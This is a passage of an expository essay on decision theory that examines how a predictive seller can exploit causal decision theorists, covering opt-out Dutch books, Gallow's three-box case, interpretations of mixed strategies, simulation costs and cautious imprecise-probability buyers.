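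For a buyer, the equivalent of pulling the cautious lever is to decline if the seller might foresee his draws, and to toss a fair coin if he is sure she can't. None of these experiments includes an opponent that adapts to the agent's past choices, as the rock-paper-scissors programs do.

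## Paying to avoid the game

A cautious buyer without an unpredictable coin declines the seller's offer, which costs him nothing. A causal buyer who knows how he will choose may instead pay her not to make it. In a sequel to the original case, Oesterheld and Conitzer have the seller make her prediction on Sunday and offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to call off the sale for $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether the buyer will pay. He knows all the rules, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

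### What Tuesday's sale is worth on Monday

On Monday the buyer can only predict what he will do on Tuesday, as anyone else might. If he has no coin and will reason causally, he knows that he will buy one of the boxes, though perhaps not which. Whichever he buys, his expected loss is 25 cents. Calling off the sale costs 20 cents, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, though he could have kept it by refusing to pay on Monday and buying neither box on Tuesday.

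He can reach the figure of −$0.25 without switching to evidential decision theory. Suppose he thinks the seller is equally likely to have predicted either box, and that her mistakes about purchasers always name the other box. If she predicted B1, there is a 75% chance that he will buy B1 and lose a dollar, and a 25% chance that he will buy B2 and gain two:

0.75 × (−$1) + 0.25 × $2 = −$0.25.

The same is true if she predicted B2. He holds her prediction fixed in each case, as a causal reasoner should. But on Monday he is uncertain what he will buy, and he expects his purchase to match her prediction.

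His beliefs about the boxes haven't changed by Tuesday, but he is now choosing the purchase, so he no longer forecasts it. Since each box is as likely to be full as empty, buying one has a causal value of $0.50. If the seller had waited until Tuesday to suggest calling off the sale, she would have had to pay him at least $0.50 to agree.

His valuation on Monday depends on how he expects to choose:

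| What he expects to do on Tuesday | Value of the sale on Monday | Does he pay $0.20 to cancel? | Causal value of the better box on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a box without a coin | −$0.25 | Yes | $0.50 |
| Toss an unpredictable coin | $0.50 | No | $0.50 |
| Decline | $0 | No | At least $1.25 |

The second row assumes that a seller who foresees the toss is equally likely to name either box. If she sometimes predicts no purchase, the sale is worth even more to the buyer. If he thinks he will toss the coin with probability t, the sale is worth 0.75t − 0.25 dollars to him on Monday. He pays only if t is below one fifteenth, so a 7% chance that he will toss the coin is enough to make him refuse to pay.

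The seller would rather he refused in the first case too, since she expects to make 25 cents from the sale and only 20 from cancelling it. She could charge up to 25 cents to cancel and he would still be willing to pay. If her accuracy is a, the limit is 3a − 2 dollars, which is one dollar if she never errs.

### Why a certain loss is different

In the original offer, the buyer loses money only on average, and causal and evidential reasoners disagree about which averages should guide a choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a loss that didn't depend on that dispute. A Dutch book is a set of deals that guarantees someone a loss, and many philosophers regard willingness to accept one as a sign of irrationality.

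A natural way to build one would be to let the buyer return his box for a small fee. He would pay, because he regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it. But he might foresee this and not buy the box. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by putting the extra choice before the sale.

One could object that this isn't a proper Dutch book, because the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that somebody else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. If she never looks inside, she knows no more about their contents than he does, and the buyer still pays.

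### Why a Nash player's valuation stays the same

Someone who expects to play a Nash equilibrium has no reason to pay on Monday, because in a zero-sum game he can expect to get the value of the game. Here that value is $0.50 if he can toss a coin and the seller wants profit. Aumann and Drèze (2008), in *Rational expectations in games*, find that the value of the game is the only expectation a player can rationally have in a two-player zero-sum game if the players have a common prior (their beliefs come from the same initial probabilities) and common knowledge of rationality (both are rational, both know this, both know that they know it, and so on).

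Before he plays, his expected payoff is an average over every combination of his act and the seller's prediction, weighted by the probability of each. In a Nash equilibrium the act and the prediction are independent, so this equals the average causal value of the acts he might take. Those acts must all have the same causal value, since otherwise he would drop the worse ones. His expected payoff on Monday therefore equals the value he gives on Tuesday to whichever act he takes.

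For the predictable buyer, the two valuations differ because the box he buys is more likely to be empty than either box is on its own. The difference is

$3 × (0.75 − 0.50) = $0.75,

which takes him from −$0.25 on Monday to $0.50 on Tuesday. In equilibrium both probabilities are one half, so the difference is zero.

The buyer and the seller agree about how often she is right, so by Aumann and Drèze's standard, a buyer who expects to lose 25 cents must expect somebody to be irrational. That would have to be the buyer himself, because once he knows which box he is taking, he should think he would do better with the other one.

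Without a coin, the buyer can't expect $0.50, but he still has no game-theoretic reason to pay. His security level is zero, which he can guarantee by refusing to pay on Monday and declining the offer on Tuesday, while paying leaves him $0.20 below it.

### Whether anything has changed by Tuesday

People often have good reasons to value the same choice differently at different times. Someone who expects to face Newcomb's problem has a causal reason, before the predictor examines him, to pay for a guarantee that he will take only one box, because the guarantee affects what the predictor puts in it. After the examination, he has a causal reason to take both. Evidential reasoners change their minds in a similar way if both boxes are transparent. Before they look, arranging to take one box is good evidence that it holds the million. Once they have looked, their choice gives them no new evidence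 about what it holds, so they take both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept both of these reversals because something happens in between to explain each one. The causal reasoner loses his influence over the box, and the evidential reasoner sees what is in it. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her prediction and the buyer learns nothing about it overnight, so the only change is that he is now making the purchase he was forecasting.

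They consider having the buyer follow on Tuesday whatever plan he would have bound himself to on Monday. This would save him the fee but wouldn't stop him from buying a box in the original one-day offer. They also imagine that his wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes Monday's decision. If she reasons causally, she pays the 20 cents, and it is hard to fault her for it if she knows what her husband will do.

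The buyer's Monday and Tuesday selves may be pursuing different ends. Spencer examines this idea by treating the stages of a person's life as players in a game. In a case Spencer adapts from Ahmed, someone first chooses between one box and two, then bets on whether a predictor foresaw the choice. The two stages can be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best by its own beliefs whatever the other does, but both would have preferred a different combination of choices. Spencer concludes that a sequence of rational choices can lead to a guaranteed loss even when a guaranteed gain was available.

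But the buyer's two selves aren't in a prisoner's dilemma. If he thinks each box is equally likely to be full, the causal values of the possible combinations are the same on both days:

| Monday's choice | Buy B1 on Tuesday | Buy B2 on Tuesday | Decline on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to cancel | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Refuse | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |

In the first row there is no sale on Tuesday, so the buyer's plans for Tuesday make no difference. Both selves rank every combination in the second row above every combination in the first. Spencer finds the same pattern when someone pays to avoid the Frustrater, and thinks it makes the preference more puzzling. The buyer pays because he can't choose a cell of the table on Monday. If he refuses to pay, he leaves the purchase to his Tuesday self, who will probably take whichever of B1 and B2 is empty.

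Spencer's objection to causal decision theory relies on the principle that a rational agent should prefer facing a decision that includes an option with a guaranteed payoff to facing one in which every option pays less. Tuesday's sale includes an option worth $0, and paying on Monday leaves the buyer with −$0.20, so paying violates the principle. Spencer allows exceptions for people who expect to choose badly, since they may need protection from themselves. But if buying a box on Tuesday is rational, the exception doesn't apply, because the buyer has no bad choice to protect himself from.

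### A foreseen mistake

Schwarz answers that buying either box isn't rational, because his version of causal decision theory requires an act to be ratifiable and neither purchase is. A buyer who pays on Monday to avoid the game is protecting himself against a mistake he expects to make on Tuesday. If he expected to stay undecided, and the seller couldn't predict what he would end up doing, he would expect to profit from the game and refuse to pay.

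Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an evidential reasoner would also pay on Monday if he knew he would reason causally on Tuesday. They therefore blame the loss on the prospect of buying a box, not on using causal decision theory on Monday. Spencer likewise thinks that avoiding the Frustrater is reasonable for someone who knows he will choose a box. He disagrees with them about whether causal decision theory is responsible for what happens on Tuesday.

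Not every causalist can give Schwarz's answer. Joyce allows the buyer to take either box once deliberation has left the two tied, so buying a box is not a mistake on his theory. A buyer who expects to follow Joyce's theory without using a coin should pay on Monday, and doing so breaks none of the theory's rules.

Even for Schwarz, it is hard to say what mistake the buyer makes if the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, because more care wouldn't help the buyer satisfy the theory. Schwarz has the intuition that declining is better than buying, and the problem would disappear if the theory could include it. If rationality instead neither permits nor forbids any of the options, he accepts that a buyer who expects to take a box should pay the 20 cents to avoid the game, and he isn't sure how bad this would be. But if rationality doesn't forbid buying a box, calling it a mistake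 relies on the intuition that it is a bad deal, which was the original objection to causal decision theory.

Schwarz has a stronger reply to another alleged Dutch book, a case of Ahmed's that he discusses in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected it and pays $1 if she didn't. The agent can then bet that she predicted correctly, winning $0.50 if she did and losing $1.50 if she didn't. Anyone who presses and bets is certain to lose 50 cents. But deciding not to press is also stable. Someone who has decided this expects the predictor to have foreseen it, so he expects to win 50 cents by betting, but to lose 50 cents if he also pressed. Schwarz thinks an agent should choose the best of the stable options, and so should not press. A buyer without a coin can't use this rule on Tuesday, because he has no stable option to choose.

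### Gallow's boxes

Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a loss that is harder to explain as protection against a mistake. Someone picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. Suppose he has picked A and thinks he will keep it with probability a. Keeping it has a causal value of 70a − 70 dollars, and swapping it has a causal value of 70a − 60 dollars after the fee. Swapping is $10 better whatever a is, so he pays. The box he ends up with is worth nothing on average, so he loses an average of $60, although he could have picked that box at the start and kept it.

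When Gallow raised the case in a comment on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz called it "still worrying". In the opt-out case, the buyer pays to avoid a purchase that seems worse than declining. But Gallow's three boxes are equally good at the first stage, so it seems odd to pay $60 to swap whichever box was picked. Swapping also seems to violate a principle that Schwarz defends in *Preference Reflection*. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one option to another whatever the answer to some question should prefer it before he knows the answer. Before picking a box, a person seems to have reason to plan on keeping it, but after picking any of the three he would rather swap.

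Gallow defends the person who swaps by comparing his successive selves to people in a tragedy of the commons, who each choose rationally but can't coordinate. Schwarz replies that such tragedies don't arise among people who care only about the same total, as these selves do. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is reliable, the first box usually contains the bill for people who will swap and is empty for people who will keep it, so the swappers were given a worse box to start with. Schwarz also concludes that swapping probably doesn't violate the principle. The predictor has already made her prediction, and swapping is better whatever she predicted, so the person should prefer to swap even before he has picked a box.

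A buyer who pays the seller 20 cents can't blame his loss on what was in the boxes in this way. Whatever they contained, he would have lost nothing by refusing to pay and then declining to buy a box.

Evidential reasoners can also lose money over a series of choices. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a series in which they predictably do worse than causal reasoners. Gallow, drawing on work by Ian Wells, imagines an evidential reasoner choosing one of two boxes for a boy who can see inside them. The first box holds $100 if a predictor who is right 90% of the time expected her to choose it, and nothing otherwise. The second always holds $10 more than the first. If the boy tells her what he sees, she will choose the second box because it holds more, though beforehand she expects it to hold only $20 in that case. If he stays silent, she will choose the first, which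 she expects to hold $90. She would give up $60 of his money to keep him quiet. This looks at least as strange as paying the seller, but she is avoiding information that would change her choice, while the buyer pays to avoid a choice he would make with the information he already has.

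## What a mixed strategy means when the opponent can predict

In the Nash equilibrium of the offer, the buyer takes each box with probability one half and gains 50 cents on average. A buyer who deliberates also ends up with a credence of one half in each box, and one who follows past frequencies buys each box half the time, yet both lose money. The one half can be the chance that a coin lands heads, a degree of belief or a frequency of purchases, and not all of these prevent a seller from predicting the next purchase.

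Game theorists disagree about which of these an equilibrium probability is. They usually describe a strategy as a plan of action, but Rubinstein (1991) argues in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that this doesn't match how they use the notion, particularly when strategies are mixed. He thinks an equilibrium strategy also describes the considerations that make the plan optimal.

### A coin

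Read most literally, a mixed strategy means that the player deliberately lets a chance device choose. In *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) call this reading naive. People do randomise, for example when they bluff in poker or pick taxpayers to audit, but usually to influence somebody. A tax office cares how often it audits and wants taxpayers to know the frequency, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between his mixture and the acts in it. In *Why Be Random?*, Icard describes the same difficulty for a driver deciding whether to run a stop sign at an empty intersection. On the usual Bayesian view, the driver may toss a coin only if stopping and driving on look equally attractive.

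An opponent who might find out the player's strategy can supply the missing motive. In the model that Reny and Robson propose, players differ in how likely they think it is that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller will learn his strategy before she fills the boxes, and that otherwise she will predict each box half the time. An even coin is worth $0.50 to him either way. Buying B1 outright is worth only

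0.9 × $0.50 + 0.1 × (−$1) = $0.35,

so he strictly prefers the coin. Reny and Robson conclude that an equilibrium mixture combines deliberate randomising by the player with uncertainty in the opponent's mind about how he will randomise.

This gives a causal reasoner a motive only if his decision to toss can still affect what the seller does. In the offer, she filled the boxes yesterday. Tossing a coin now can't change what she found out about him, so he ignores the 15-cent difference. If he tosses anyway, he gets the equilibrium payoff only if she can't foresee how the coin lands.

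### Private tastes

John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that players can produce nearly the same frequencies without tossing a coin. Suppose the buyer slightly prefers the colour of one box, by up to five cents. His preference varies from day to day, and the seller can't detect it. If she predicts each box half the time, he takes the one he prefers. He has a definite reason for every purchase, but his choices look random to her. As these private differences shrink towards zero, the players' behaviour approaches the mixed equilibrium.

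Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a related reading, on which the player's act depends on factors that don't affect his payoff. They object that people can usually give reasons for their choices, and that such behaviour would be fragile. If a manager's pricing depended on what he had for breakfast, for example, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. They add that people who rely on this reading rarely say what the hidden factors are.

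Harsanyi's buyer does have a small reason for his choice, but a seller who predicts people will look for this kind of factor. If she can tell three times in four which colour he prefers that day, she predicts 75% of his purchases correctly, and the five cents he gains from the colour don't make up for losing 25. He would then have reason to take the box he likes less, which is full 75% of the time, so his habit of choosing by colour is no longer an equilibrium strategy.

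The probabilities can also describe a population in which half the buyers always take B1 and half always take B2. This reading has the same weakness, because the seller profits if she can recognise which kind of buyer she faces.

### The seller's belief

On Robert Aumann's reading, the buyer takes a box, and the probability of one half measures the seller's uncertainty about which one. The buyer doesn't need to flip a coin or have a taste in colours that varies. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) prove that two players' beliefs about each other form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, that both are rational, and what each believes the other will do.

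The proof for the offer starts by supposing that the seller is certain the buyer will take B1. She would then predict B1, he would know this, and he would take B2. So she must give each box some probability of being taken. Since she knows his beliefs and knows that he is rational, both purchases must be best replies to his beliefs, which means he thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box. By the same argument, both predictions must be best replies to her beliefs, so she thinks he is equally likely to take either box.

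The theorem doesn't determine what the buyer will do. Osborne and Rubinstein complain that on this reading an equilibrium predicts only that each player will choose some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs.

A seller who is right 75% of the time also has better information than the theorem allows. Suppose that whenever she is wrong about a purchaser, she has predicted the other box. Then on some days she gives B1 a probability of 0.75, and on other days she gives B2 that probability. Her probability for each box averages one half over many days, but it isn't one half on any given day. If the buyer knew which box she thought more likely today, he would take the other one and gain 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25 on average. She keeps her advantage only because he doesn't know her belief, and the theorem assumes that he does.

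The handbook chapter *Epistemic Game Theory* raises the more general doubt that the conditions such theorems need are often too strong to justify an equilibrium. It suggests that learning may justify Nash equilibrium better. But learning can also fail against a predictor, as it did for the buyer who followed past frequencies and lost a dollar every round.

### The buyer's belief

Skyrms and Arntzenius treat the uncertainty as the buyer's own. Arntzenius regards deliberation as a "crutch" for explaining the theory, because an ideally rational buyer would be evenly divided between the boxes from the start. He connects this with game theory by having each player treat the others as he would treat states of nature. But the seller's prediction, unlike a state of nature such as the weather, is correlated with how the buyer's indecision will end.

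| What the one half stands for | Does the buyer average $0.50? | Is he indifferent between the boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of a coin | Yes, if the seller can't foresee how it lands | Yes |
| His private tastes | Yes, if she can't detect them | No, he prefers one |
| The seller's belief about him | Only if she has no better information | Yes |
| His own belief about what he will do | Only if she can't foresee what he ends up doing | Yes |

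The payoff in every case depends on whether the seller's prediction is statistically independent of the buyer's purchase. Flipping a good coin is the most dependable way to make them independent. Indifference is much easier to achieve than independence, since the buyer can become indifferent just by thinking about the boxes.

### Who moves first

Rubinstein also argues that a model of a game should include the factors the players perceive as relevant, which need not match the physical rules. The seller and a causal buyer perceive the offer differently. As far as her profits are concerned, she might as well have filled the boxes after watching him choose, while he sees two boxes whose contents nobody can now change.

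In game theory, a leader is a player who commits before his opponent responds. If the buyer had to choose an act openly before the seller filled the boxes, he would lose a dollar by buying either box and nothing by declining, so he should decline. If he could instead commit to choosing a box by coin toss, and she knew only the coin's odds and not how it lands, a fair coin would still earn him $0.50 on average. Leading therefore doesn't hurt him if he can randomise.

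Conitzer (2016) discusses leaders who commit to mixed strategies. This problem can be rewritten as an ordinary sequential game, but Conitzer argues that it is still worth studying separately. In the seller's offer, treating the buyer as a leader changes what his choice can cause.

Suppose the seller really did wait for the buyer to choose before filling the boxes. The buyer writes his choice on a slip of paper, a clerk misreads a quarter of the slips, and the seller fills the boxes according to what the clerk tells her. A causal reasoner would decline this offer, because buying B1 would cause B1 to be empty three times in four. The original offer has the same percentages, but the money is already in place, so switching from B1 to B2 at the last moment would not move it. A causal reasoner therefore thinks the leader model correctly describes how well buyers do but is wrong about what would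 have happened if they had acted differently. He also has reason to reject the model because treating predictors as moving second would commit him to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

An evidential reasoner declines both times, because the conditional values are the same whether the seller uses a prediction or a clerk. A buyer who cares only about his security level also declines both times, so he doesn't need to decide which model is right.

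### When one player can simulate the other

A seller who runs a copy of the buyer comes close to moving second. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that if two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine can't both predict its opponents perfectly and take part in the game. The seller avoids this problem because the buyer isn't simulating her.

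In *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz considers a more symmetrical case. Two people who can't communicate each choose option 1 or option 2. Each gets 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. They know that they are perfect duplicates in identical surroundings in a deterministic world, so they are certain to choose the same option. This seems to make option 2 better. But anyone who expects the other to choose option 2 has a causal reason to choose option 1. Schwarz explains that a small change in one person's brain would have been enough for that person to choose differently, without a similar change in the other's. Schwarz wanted causal decision theory to recommend option 2 but wasn't sure how it could.

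This game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses option 1 with probability one third. Both options are then worth 2 × ⅔ ≈ 1.33. But a commenter on the post noticed that the duplicates' coins would land the same way. Duplicates using the equilibrium mixture would therefore average ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 1 ≈ 0.67, which is half the equilibrium value and less than the 1 they would get by always choosing option 2.

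Simulation can also cost money, and a seller may not always want to pay for it. Suppose she can pay 30 cents to learn exactly what a buyer will do, including the results of any random draws. Otherwise she guesses evenly between the boxes. If she simulates a fraction s of buyers, someone who buys can expect

s × (−$1) + (1 − s) × $0.50 = 0.5 − 1.5s dollars.

This is zero when s is one third. If the buyer buys a box with probability b, simulating earns the seller b − 0.30 dollars and guessing earns her −0.5b. These are equal when b = 0.2. In equilibrium, she simulates a third of buyers, the buyer buys a box a fifth of the time, and she correctly predicts ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔ of purchases. The buyer breaks even on average, and the seller loses ten cents per visitor. To predict 75% of purchases correctly, she would have to simulate half the buyers, and then these buyers would all decline.

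This calculation assumes that if the buyer had acted differently, the simulation would have too. A causal reasoner facing the boxes denies this, since the simulation has already run, so the model gives him no reason to decline. But the model does apply to someone who writes a buyer's program before the seller copies it. The programmer moves first, so even one who reasons causally should write a program that declines, unless the program can use a coin that the simulation won't reproduce.

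Oesterheld says on the podcast AXRP that credible commitments are easier to imagine for artificial agents than for people, because somebody can change an agent's code. He also thinks that models in which players can read each other's source code fit some human organisations reasonably well. For example, outsiders can partly predict what the US Congress will do from its rules and what its members say.

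### Four meanings of "exploited"

People who ask whether the seller exploits the buyer may mean any of four things. The buyer may accept a bad deal, one that he himself expects to leave him worse off than refusing. He may regret the deal, because it looks worse than refusing once he knows which act he has chosen. He may fall below his guarantee, averaging less than his security level given the means he has. Or he may suffer a sure loss, ending up poorer however the uncertain events turn out.

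The table applies these tests to a causal buyer facing a seller who predicts correctly 75% of the time, except in repeated play, where the seller knows the buyer's rule. In the case where the buyer is punished for randomizing, the seller always detects it.

| What the buyer does | Accepts a bad deal? | Regrets it? | Falls below his guarantee? | Sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offer: buys a box | No, worth at least $0.50 | Yes, −$0.25 | Yes, −$0.25 against $0 | No |
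| Free coin: tosses it | No, worth $0.50 | No, $0.50 | No | No |
| Free coin: buys without tossing | No, worth at least $0.50 | Yes, −$0.25 | Yes, −$0.25 against $0.50 | No |
| Punished coin: buys without tossing | No, worth at least $0.50 | Yes, −$0.25 | Yes, −$0.25 against $0 | No |
| Repeated play: follows past frequencies | No, worth at least $0.50 | No, he misses the pattern | Yes, −$1 a round against $0 | Yes |
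| Opt-out: pays $0.20 on Monday | No, $0.05 better than refusing | No, still $0.05 better | Yes, −$0.20 against $0 | Yes |

The seller doesn't need to deceive the buyer, because the buyer never accepts a deal he considers bad. The buyer still falls below his guarantee in every row except the one where he tosses the coin. Regret is a less reliable sign of trouble than this shortfall, because the buyer who follows past frequencies loses the most without regretting it, and a buyer who declines the plain offer will wish he had bought a box even though he loses nothing.

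### Whether the equilibrium reasoner is exploited

The best argument that a deliberating buyer is exploited is that he could have guaranteed himself zero by declining, without randomizing or knowing anything about the seller's methods. He knows that people who reason as he does lose 25 cents on average, and that her entire profit comes from predicting them. He would therefore have to agree that an introduction to another such buyer is worth 25 cents to her.

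A causalist can answer that falling below a guarantee isn't always a mistake, since most investors risk ending up with less than they could have kept in cash. But investors take that risk because they expect to do better on average, while the buyer gets less than his guarantee even on average. To defend the buyer, the causalist needs to explain why the buyer should ignore that average when he chooses.

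Joyce's explanation is that until the choice is irrevocable, the buyer can't know that he has taken B1, and the evidence he has favors buying over declining. On this view, the seller profits from a correlation the buyer can't change, and his reasoning contains no error for her to exploit.

The reply is that he already knows that either purchase loses money on average. Joyce would say that this combines judgments from two states of belief, one in which he has chosen B1 and one in which he has chosen B2, and that he is in neither while he deliberates. Whether a person may rely on a conclusion he would reach in either state is close to the question that first divided causal and evidential reasoners.

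Joyce also suspects that intuitions about Murder Lesion reflect a bias towards the status quo. He suggests that some readers will be less comfortable holding fire if the despot is on his way to kill ten people. Similarly, suppose the buyer has already lost a dollar in the seller's shop. He can leave with that loss, or buy a box and end up either two dollars down or one dollar up. Buying may now feel more tempting, but people who buy still end up 25 cents worse off on average than people who leave.

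Arntzenius provides a different defence, by showing that evidential reasoners can also lose money predictably. Suppose the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 or loses 1. Before each game, a gambler learns whether she is going to win her bet. If she is going to win, she would rather win 2, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose 1. An evidential reasoner therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and averages

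0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.70.

A causal reasoner ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and averages 0.70. So if a predictable loss were enough to refute a theory, it would refute both theories. But the loss to the seller is easier to arrange, because the seller only has to guess right slightly more than half the time, while the announcer has to know how the game will end.

By game theory's own standard, as Aumann and Brandenburger state it, a player is rational if his act maximises his expected payoff given his beliefs, including his knowledge of that act. This amounts to requiring a ratifiable act, and without a coin the buyer has none. Game theory can show that the buyer earns less than he could have guaranteed, but this definition can't be used to show that declining would have been rational.

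### A buyer who assumes the worst

The cautious buyer judges each act by the least favourable of several probability distributions, a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. This buyer avoids the loss in the plain offer but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

One way to choose the distributions is to suppose that the buyer has no definite opinion about what he will do. If he is going to buy a box, his credence that it will be B1 could be anything from 0 to 1. When the seller's mistakes always name the other box, the probability that she predicted B1 is then anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. In its worst case, each box is full with probability 0.25 and is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he declines. The conditional value of buying a box is also −$0.25, although he hasn't used conditional values to choose.

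In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, the same method gives a range of 0.01 to 0.99 for the probability that the opaque box holds $1 million. Taking only that box has a worst-case expected value of $10,000, and taking both has one of $11,000, so the agent takes both. An act that pays more than another whatever the boxes contain also has the higher worst-case expected value.

The cautious buyer also strictly prefers choosing a box by a fair coin toss over buying either box outright, because the even mixture is worth $0.50 under every distribution in his set. An ordinary causal reasoner never strictly prefers the mixture to both boxes. If the seller predicts every toss, the cautious buyer declines. On Monday he expects to decline on Tuesday, so he refuses to pay the 20 cents. The seller can't profit by raising the prize to get him to buy. If her accuracy is a and the prize is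 z dollars, he buys without a coin only when (1 − a)z is greater than 1, and at such prizes she loses money.

These results depend on how wide his range is. He declines at a prize of $3 only if his range includes a probability above two thirds that she predicted B1, and likewise for B2. If his range runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, his expected profit from either box is at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he buys. In repeated play, the record could narrow his range this much. When the seller faces a buyer who follows past frequencies, each box is full half the time, and a cautious buyer who relied on those totals would start buying too.

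He may also have trouble carrying out his plan to use the coin. The plan is worth $0.50 before the toss. But if the coin comes up heads, he has to buy B1, which is worth −$0.25 by his rule, so he would rather keep his dollar. To benefit from the coin, he must stick to the plan even when it is no longer his best option by that rule.

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another objection. Buying B1 and buying B2 are roughly complementary bets, because whenever one box is empty the other is full. Some philosophers think a rational agent should always accept at least one of two such bets. An agent with a single probability distribution does, which is how the seller profits. Seamus Bradley has argued that an agent with imprecise beliefs need not accept either, and that this can protect him from Dutch books of other kinds. But it can also make him turn down good bets. If a stranger who couldn't predict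 the buyer had tossed a coin to decide which box to fill, and the buyer didn't know this, he might be just as unsure where the money was and decline a purchase that would have earned him 50 cents on average.
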